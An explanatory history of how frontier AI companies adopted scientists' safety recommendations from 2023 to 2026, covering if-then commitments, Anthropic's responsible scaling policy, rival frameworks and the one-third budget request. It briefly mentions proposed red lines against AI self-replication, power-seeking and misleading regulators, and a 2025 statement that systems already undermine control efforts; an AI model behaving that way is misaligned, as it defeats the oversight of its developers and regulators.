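# What AI companies adopted of scientists' safety recommendations: if-then commitments and outside scrutiny, 2023–2026

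## What scientists asked AI companies to do

Since 2023, leading AI researchers have published open letters, consensus papers and declarations about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They address some of their requests to governments and others to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many companies have taken up, at least in form, the request for if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if a model turns out to have a stated dangerous capability. Developers publish these promises in safety frameworks, documents that set out their tests, safeguards and decision rules for severe risks. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had one, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the number had more than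 doubled that year. California and the European Union have turned parts of these promises into legal duties.

Besides if-then commitments, overlapping groups of scientists asked within three years for an immediate pause, mandatory audits, a ban on superintelligence and a third of research budgets for safety. Some of these requests are hard to reconcile with if-then commitments, which let a company keep building as long as its protections keep pace.

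### The pause letter

The earliest appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the physicist John Hopfield; and Elon Musk. The institute also listed three DeepMind research scientists among the prominent names.

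The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts should develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called on developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, a system of auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

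The letter had over 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. By August 2026 it had 31,810.

The proposed pause applied to any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its specific abilities and whether or not anyone had found a danger. This made the request simple to state, but anyone who expected GPT-4's successors to be harmless could easily refuse it.

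In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did many of the same scientists. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request specific enough to judge whether a company has met it.

### "Managing AI Risks", 2023 and 2024

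In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made much more detailed requests, dividing the work between companies and governments. Its 24 authors included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and legal and policy scholars from China and the West. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter seven months earlier, but the paper does not repeat the call for a pause.

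The scientists asked major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They also asked companies to make if-then commitments, promptly stating which specific precautions they would adopt if one of their systems turned out to have a specific "red-line" capability. These commitments should be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and were meant "to bridge the time until regulations are in place".

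Most of the paper's governance requests concerned those regulations. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to require model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and to monitor the use of supercomputers. Regulators should be able to examine advanced systems before deployment for abilities such as self-replication or breaking into computers. Developers should be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development, or to pause it in response to worrying capabilities.

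The journal *Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024, with 25 authors. Both requests to companies survived the revision. The important additions were on the government side:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked of companies | If-then commitments, detailed and independently scrutinised | The same |
| Asked of companies and public funders | At least one-third of AI R&D budgets for safety and ethical use | The same |
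| Access that governments should secure | Regulators evaluate advanced systems before deployment | External auditors also get white-box access |
| Proof that governments should demand | No safety case | Developers must make a safety case |

White-box access means access to a model's outputs and its internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the values it computes as it runs). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to refutation, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the risk is acceptable, whereas under the 2023 proposals a regulator would have had to find the dangerous ability.

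In both versions, the scientists said companies could make if-then commitments immediately and on their own. They wanted regulators to require white-box access and safety cases, and did not ask companies to volunteer them. A developer that offers either one without a legal duty has therefore done more than the paper asked of it, but a government that relies on such offers has not followed the paper's recommendation to require them.

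### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also convened a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The joint statement, published in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), makes one direct request of developers, which is again to devote a third of AI research and development spending to safety. Its other proposals would need governments to make independent audits mandatory and to define red lines. If a system crossed one, every copy would have to be shut down immediately. Developers would have to show regulators in advance that their systems would stay within the lines, and Russell said that if they could not, "they cannot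 build or deploy their systems."

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied the lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
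- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The signatories said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines, and repeated the request for a third of research budgets. They then took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Some signatories worked in the industry themselves. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI for Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic for the next two meetings.

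IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), drawn up in Venice that September, describes how states might enforce red lines. It proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be coming close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but a developer whose model exceeded them would have to give the authorities a high-confidence safety case before deployment. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further. The signatories wanted more than testing for these models because, they wrote, it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". They also wrote that their approach built on companies' voluntary commitments "such as responsible scaling policies", the earliest kind of safety framework.

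At the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for safety assurance from frontier developers, red lines that countries could verify, and research into AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from an organisation that follows AI safety in China, noted that the statement was more urgent in tone than earlier ones. Those had placed the risks largely in the future, it observed, while this one described systems that already undermined their creators' efforts to control them.

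The fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, covered AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists asked developers directly for several measures, including identity checks for users of the most capable hacking models and early access for people who defend computer systems. In the full text, which Tsinghua University also published, they called for governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and delayed release, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

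### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new appeal. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao all signed this one, along with eight Nobel laureates and some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The preamble, quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that many leading companies aim to build it within a decade. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures.

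Like the pause letter, the call to prohibit superintelligence does not depend on a test revealing a dangerous capability. However, it gives companies no task of their own, whereas the pause letter did. A company could refuse to build superintelligence, but that alone would not amount to a prohibition.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of "if-then commitments" in 2023, credits the term to the scientists' paper. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he works through the example of the risk that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that far more people could make them.

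The commitment takes effect when a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of a dangerous capability. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

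Someone then has to test whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group made and released a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that is similarly difficult to work with. More often, they ask the model questions that are easier than the real job. If the model does badly even though the testers tried hard to draw out its best performance, it probably could not guide a novice through the whole process. A good score is weaker evidence that it could, because the model may have memorised similar material. For this reason, a company can leave a safety margin by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

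The company must then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. It needs both safeguards because anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

If the safeguards are not ready, the company must not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, is a little less strict about models that already exist. A company that cannot protect such a model's weights should secure them as well as it can and build no more models like it until its security is good enough. Either kind of provision is a halt clause.

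People can agree on if-then commitments without agreeing on when the danger will come, or whether it will. Those who expect it soon get early safeguards, while those who think it remote give up little beyond the cost of testing. However, the commitments depend on reliable tests, and Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely. The commitments are also poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, and a careful company may stop while a careless rival continues. Karnofsky and METR would both allow an escape clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if competitors proceed without equivalent ones, though METR adds that a developer using it should openly admit that its work is no longer safe. Neither believes that voluntary promises will be enough.

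### Five questions about any adoption

A company can publish something that looks like an if-then commitment and still promise very little. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. Is the trigger specific? "A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, as measured by these tests" is a trigger that people can argue about. "Serious risk" leaves the company to decide afterwards what it meant.
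2. Is the response specific? In 2024, as the Carnegie Endowment primer records, OpenAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind's listed possible safeguards but left the choice among them to case-by-case judgement.
3. Is it public? Employees may hold a company to an internal rule, but scientists, customers and legislators cannot.
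4. Can an outsider check it? Publishing a promise lets people read it. To find out whether the company kept it, they need test results, records or access to the model.
5. Can the company change it alone? A developer that can rewrite its threshold in the week a model reaches it has made a weaker promise than one that needs someone else's consent.

The first four follow fairly directly from Bengio and colleagues' request for specific measures, specific capabilities and independent scrutiny. Their 2023 paper does not address the fifth. METR came closer when it asked for safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to a policy, but a company can meet that standard and still withdraw the promise after due notice and careful thought.

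## Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy and who inspired it

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to publish a safety framework, which it called a responsible scaling policy (RSP). ARC Evals, the evaluator now known as METR, used the same name when it published its own account of the idea a week later. Bengio and colleagues did not ask companies for if-then commitments until late October, so Anthropic was not responding to their published paper, although some of the same scientists may have influenced the policy in other ways.

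### AI Safety Levels

The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures guarded against the dangers of having a model at all, above all theft of its weights, and determined whether the company could continue training. Deployment measures applied as soon as anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

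ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018, and required nothing. Anthropic put its current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. A model at this level might answer questions about biological weapons, but its answers would either repeat what a search engine could find or be too unreliable to be useful. The safeguards were mostly existing practice, such as usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, and limits on which employees could access the model's weights. They overlapped substantially with the voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July.

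ASL-3 brought much heavier duties. A model would qualify if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks alone. It would also qualify if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 percent success rate on a listed set of tasks. In both cases Anthropic would count anything the model could do after further work costing less than 1 percent of its training, which is almost certainly enough to undo its refusals. A model able to explain how to make a weapon would therefore still be at ASL-3 even if it had been trained to refuse.

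Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would make its security strong enough that hackers, terrorists and industrial spies were unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could not do so without significant expense. Before deploying one, it would have world-class experts attack the model with all its protections switched on, probably for dozens of hours per subject. It would deploy the model only if the experts could not get any help that significantly enabled a catastrophe. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted this condition with a mere promise to run such tests.

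Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined. It promised to write the ASL-4 definition and tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level. Unlike biosafety levels, which refer to existing pathogens, the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had yet built, and the company compared defining them to "building the airplane while flying it". It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, survive on its own in the real world, or greatly speed up a hostile AI programme.

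The misuse threshold for ASL-3 was also rather vague. Anthropic was still developing its tests for biological weapons with outside experts, and admitted that people disagreed about which threats to test for. An outsider with the task list could have argued about whether a model had passed the self-replication threshold, but there was no comparable figure for a "substantial" increase in the risk of misuse.

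### From a warning sign to a pause

Anthropic said it would test its models every three months, and also whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. It therefore rises when researchers find a more efficient method, even if they use no more chips.

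Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold margin of effective compute between the two points. If the warning comes at 1 unit of effective compute, for example, the real threshold is at 6. A model tested at slightly under 1 unit would not trigger the warning, but it would have slightly under 4 units at the next test, which should trigger the warning before the model reaches 6. This works only if the margin really is about sixfold, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put an upper bound on what a model can do.

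After a warning, training could continue if the containment measures for the next level were ready. If they were not, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could resume training after writing a better test and formally updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. A halt clause, which Anthropic later dropped, committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

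Most of the oversight was internal. A staff member, the responsible scaling officer, would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic would publish test results "where possible", but none of its eight procedural commitments gave an outside auditor a role. The policy also had a narrow escape clause. If, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

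### ARC Evals' template

In METR's view, a good RSP has five parts, and Anthropic's policy has something under each heading:

- **Limits** are the observations about dangerous capabilities that would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. Anthropic's are the ASL thresholds.
- **Protections** are the safeguards needed to contain the risk, which Anthropic divides into containment and deployment.
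- **Evaluation** covers the procedures for catching early warning signs, such as the tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute.
- **Response** is what the developer does if a model passes the limits before better protections are ready. It should be prepared to pause, and to treat any dangerous model with sufficient caution.
- **Accountability** means that the developer carries out its promises, that important stakeholders can verify this, that third parties can criticise the policy, and that nobody changes it in a rushed or opaque way.

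Anthropic's policy was weakest on accountability. Its process for making changes was reasonably clear, but outsiders would have had trouble verifying much.

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months, that third parties would then compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators could eventually learn from the companies' experience and hire some of the people involved. A month after publishing its post on RSPs, METR edited it because readers worried that it seemed to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one.

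### The order of events

In Anthropic's video *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei dates the idea behind the policy to late 2022, when he was talking to Paul Christiano. Christiano, a former colleague at OpenAI, had founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals. They first considered a single cap on scaling that would last until researchers had solved certain safety problems. It seemed strange to have one cap and then remove it, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter safeguards. Amodei recalled thinking that a third party should design the scheme, since other companies would be less likely to adopt one from a competitor. Christiano designed it while Anthropic worked on its own version.

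| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Amodei and Christiano discuss thresholds, by Amodei's account |
| 22 March 2023 | The pause letter asks for shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts |
| May 2023 | Researchers publish *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, on testing for dangerous capabilities |
| 21 July 2023 | Companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | The UK's technology secretary asks companies to publish their safety policies |
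| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its template |
| Late October 2023 | Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors ask for if-then commitments |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is developing a Preparedness Framework |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies, and the UK publishes a list of good practices |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |
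| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |

The pause letter came out six months before the policy, and both make further scaling depend on safety procedures. But the letter called for shared procedures, outside audits and an immediate pause, while Anthropic wrote its own procedures, kept most of the checking inside the company and promised to pause only after a warning sign. If Amodei's memory is right, the policy's central idea is older than the letter. But he was speaking well after the event, and at least one point in his account fits the published dates poorly. He recalled that Anthropic announced its policy within a month or two after Christiano announced the concept, but the company published its policy a week before the ARC Evals post.

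### Credits and shared people

Acknowledgements from 2023 support Amodei's account of Christiano's role. Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit" of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It also named emerging policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content of RSPs. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, likewise credited ARC Evals with proposing the idea and Anthropic with implementing a version of it.

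None of these acknowledgements mentions the pause letter, which is fairly good evidence about who helped to write the policy. It is weaker evidence about why Anthropic thought the work worth doing, or worth publishing, in 2023, because a company is unlikely to thank campaigners who have just told it to stop.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* is a better link between the policy and the scientists. By May 2023, Bengio, who co-led the October appeal, was already working on this paper about dangerous-capability tests with Christiano, who designed RSPs, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the first company to adopt one. Another co-author, Allan Dafoe, later helped to introduce Google DeepMind's framework. The October paper cites this work when it calls for better ways to detect hazardous capabilities. It cites neither Anthropic's policy nor ARC Evals' template, although both had been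 public for about a month.

UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records that, on the day Anthropic published its policy, ministers also listed both Bengio and Christiano as advisers to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. David Krueger, another author of the October paper, was going to work with the taskforce on its research programme. Ideas could have passed between them in either direction. Given the dates, Christiano's design is at least as likely to have influenced the scientists' request as the reverse.

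### What the UK government asked for

The White House commitments of July 2023 included testing, information sharing and protection of model weights. The British government wanted companies to go further, and in September its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

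On the same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices that companies could choose from. The first is "responsible capability scaling", which the government did not count among the practices companies had promised in July. Developers should set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards are not in place. The thresholds should be clear enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. Like Anthropic, the government recommended a safety margin to avoid overshooting the thresholds. It also wanted companies to tell governments when a model reached a threshold and to accept outside verification, such as independent audits. In these respects the British list came closer than Anthropic's policy to the independent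 scrutiny that the scientists had just requested.

Officials said they had drawn on companies, academics and civil society, and noted that several developers were already practising responsible capability scaling. The government was therefore promoting an existing idea. Donelan nevertheless claimed a good deal of credit for the publications. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a record of parliamentary proceedings, she says "we secured the publication" of the main companies' policies and describes responsible capability scaling as a kind of smoke alarm for developers.

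Fifteen academics and other experts compared the six published policies with the list's 42 practices, and no company met more than 82 percent. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published their scores.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to have frameworks

OpenAI (2023) announced its forthcoming Preparedness Framework in a document subtitled "An Update for the UK AI Safety Summit". It planned to track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and to set out actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes. The company said it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" (RSP) because better algorithms, for example, can dramatically raise a model's capabilities without a significant increase in scale. There was little substantive disagreement here, since Anthropic and METR had both defined scaling to include such improvements. But the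 explanation shows that OpenAI had RSPs in mind while preparing its own framework.

OpenAI also had its own precedent, a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability threshold. OpenAI was already using this threshold before the pause letter, when it released GPT-4, the first model to meet it. But the board had no say over whether to train a model. OpenAI said that lessons from the GPT-4 review would inform the new framework. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI presented the framework as part of its progress on promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

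Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit, which became the main channel for spreading such documents. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described three steps. The company would identify "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, run early-warning tests for them, and apply a mitigation plan when a model triggered a warning. The first levels concerned autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025.

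Google DeepMind's testing schedule was close to Anthropic's. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would retest its models after every sixfold increase in computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists a sixfold safety buffer. Another post there, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expresses the hope that the company had simply rushed to publish something before the Seoul summit.

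Anca Dragan is the clearest personal link between the scientists who asked for if-then commitments and a company that made them. She was at the University of California, Berkeley, when she co-wrote the October paper, and seven months later she introduced Google DeepMind's framework with Helen King and Allan Dafoe. Google DeepMind (2025) also named her among the leaders of the next version, which Lewis Ho and four colleagues developed.

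Dragan's arrival does not show that she brought the idea with her. She and her co-authors wrote that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team had coordinated the project, and that it built on the company's research into testing. Dafoe and Ho had been working on such tests since at least May 2023, when they co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The announcement says the framework follows "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which is the British government's term. Dragan may have strengthened the project or sped it up, but Google DeepMind could well have produced a framework without her.

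### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had been the first to release a responsible scaling policy and that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. He added that Anthropic had often caused competitors to follow it. The company had hoped for this from the start. When it announced the policy, it described a "race to the top" in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems.

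He is right that Anthropic came first. OpenAI's framework followed three months later and Google DeepMind's after eight, which is somewhat longer than "a few months". In 2024, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, interviewed Anthropic's Nick Joseph, and the presenter said that the three biggest AI companies all had such a policy. The similar test intervals suggest that Google DeepMind had studied Anthropic's design, and OpenAI's comment on the name suggests that it had too. Anthropic had also shown that a company could keep selling its products after publishing a promise to pause.

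But the rivals gave other reasons. OpenAI pointed to its Deployment Safety Board and Google DeepMind to its own research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to satisfy laws in California and the EU, draws on RSPs "first introduced by METR", without mentioning Anthropic. If Amodei and Christiano gave the design to a third party so that competitors would accept it more easily, this is roughly the result they would have wanted. It also makes Anthropic's separate influence hard to measure, as does the fact that all the companies had received the same request from the UK government.

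*Anthropic leadership conversation*, a more sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the company "a little credit" for the spread of RSPs. In the discussion below it, two commenters mainly disputed a different claim, made by Clark, that other labs quickly copied Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities. One, who had worked on early tests of this kind, recalled that they began in the summer of 2022 at all three leading companies. The other remembered the proposal from April 2022 but knew of no team doing the work that August. Their recollections suggest that rivals did not need Anthropic to teach them testing, but leave open whether those rivals would have published thresholds and promised to act on them.

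### Shaped or echoed?

The policy might have appeared without the scientists. The evidence for this includes the conversations of late 2022, the early tests and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. By the time of the pause letter, people inside the companies and at the Alignment Research Center had most of the policy's elements. The October paper came too late to affect Anthropic's text, and OpenAI announced its plans within days of it. On this view, the scientists gave a good name to something that was already happening. The weakness of this argument is that nearly a year passed between Amodei's first conversation with Christiano and a public commitment, and companies never publish many of the sensible ideas they discuss.

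Public warnings may explain why Anthropic published this policy. In 2023 politicians began to ask companies what they were doing about extreme risks, after prominent scientists had signed the pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk*. METR wrote that RSPs should appeal to people who "seek things like moratoriums on AI development", so the campaign for a pause was part of the debate when METR presented the idea. Anthropic acknowledged the influence of government proposals. Bengio also helped to write the earlier research, without which no one could say what a threshold should measure. Christiano is himself a scientist, and scientists plainly shaped the policy if the term includes the small circle of people who study dangerous capabilities. The evidence that the public letters had an influence is more circumstantial, and nobody at Anthropic credits them with the decision to publish, either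 in the policy or in the co-founders' conversation.

The later statements were most likely to make a difference in 2024. By then the scientists had supplied the phrase "if-then commitments", Dragan was at Google DeepMind, and the governments at Bletchley had agreed on a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, according to the UK Parliament statement on the summit. A request from Nobel and Turing laureates also made it harder to dismiss such promises as one company's marketing. Still, OpenAI addressed its plans to the UK summit, and Google DeepMind used the UK's terminology. The evidence that government pressure spread the policies is stronger than the evidence that any scientist statement did, though scientists were advising the government that applied the pressure.

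On balance, the scientists' paper of October 2023 echoed a design specialists had already worked out. The pause letter probably added to the political pressure that got such designs published, but this is an inference from timing.

Internal records could settle much of this. Anthropic's co-founders remember an unusually large number of drafts. If a draft from before March 2023 already contained thresholds, safeguards and a plan to publish, it would be hard to argue that the pause letter influenced the policy. If the plan to publish first appeared in the spring or summer, emails from those months might show whether staff were worried about the letter, the White House or something else. The exact date of Donelan's request also matters, because a request sent in early September could have affected when Anthropic released its policy. Researchers would also want Google DeepMind's drafts from before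 and after Dragan's arrival, and OpenAI's first proposal for the Preparedness Framework. ARC Evals' correspondence with the developers it was consulting would help separate the influence of its template from that of Anthropic's example.

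## The request for a third of research budgets

The scientists' other direct request to companies was to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This also required no new law, but no leading developer appears to have promised it or reported doing it. The closest commitment was a pledge of computing power that OpenAI made three months before the scientists' paper and reportedly did not keep.

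### Why a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued for more safety research because companies were putting vast resources into making AI more powerful, while only an estimated 1–3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Developers can often make models more capable by building bigger ones and training them with more computing power, but the scientists did not expect this to solve the main safety problems. They thought extra research might achieve a good deal because so few people had worked on many of these problems, though they could not say whether it would succeed in time.

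None of this justifies one-third in particular. The paper calls the amount "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a company that spent one-third on safety and the rest on capabilities would spend twice as much on capabilities. The 1–3 percent estimate is based on publications, so it is a poor guide to any company's spending.

The money was meant for work that included making models honest and reliable, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues also included "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", which is broad enough to cover some of the ordinary work of making a product fit to sell.

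### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a fixed amount, because it was a share of computing power already secured, whereas the scientists asked for a share of the research budget, which grows as the company grows.

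Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, so its pledge came to 20. Once the total had grown tenfold to 1,000, those 20 units would be 2 percent of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes a little over two years. The table is based on the assumption that this growth continued into 2026.

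| | Total computing power | Share if the team got 20 units every year | Share if it got 5 units a year for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because OpenAI never settled what it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team as saying that nobody had told the team which of these readings was right. The promise might have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and the bulk of the computing power in the fourth. On that reading, nobody could show before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

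About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 percent of the July 2023 total. Its computing power came from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more between reassessments. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, but Leike complained publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

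Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. *Science* published the scientists' renewed request for a third of research budgets on 20 May, three days after Leike's resignation.

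OpenAI may since have spent the promised amount on safety through other teams. This would not be difficult if its computing power has kept growing at the same rate, because 20 units would now be less than 1 percent of the total. But the team needed the chips in 2023 and 2024, and according to Kahn the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, also grades AI companies on safety. In its survey of the companies, it asks roughly how many full-time technical staff work in teams focused on safety research. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, only the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, gave a number, 20 to 30 people. Z.ai was again the only company to give a number in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, answering "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic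 and Meta named their teams or research areas without saying how many people worked in them. Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Even Z.ai's two numbers are hard to compare, because the first covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the second covered a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. Z.ai may have halved its safety staff or counted different people.

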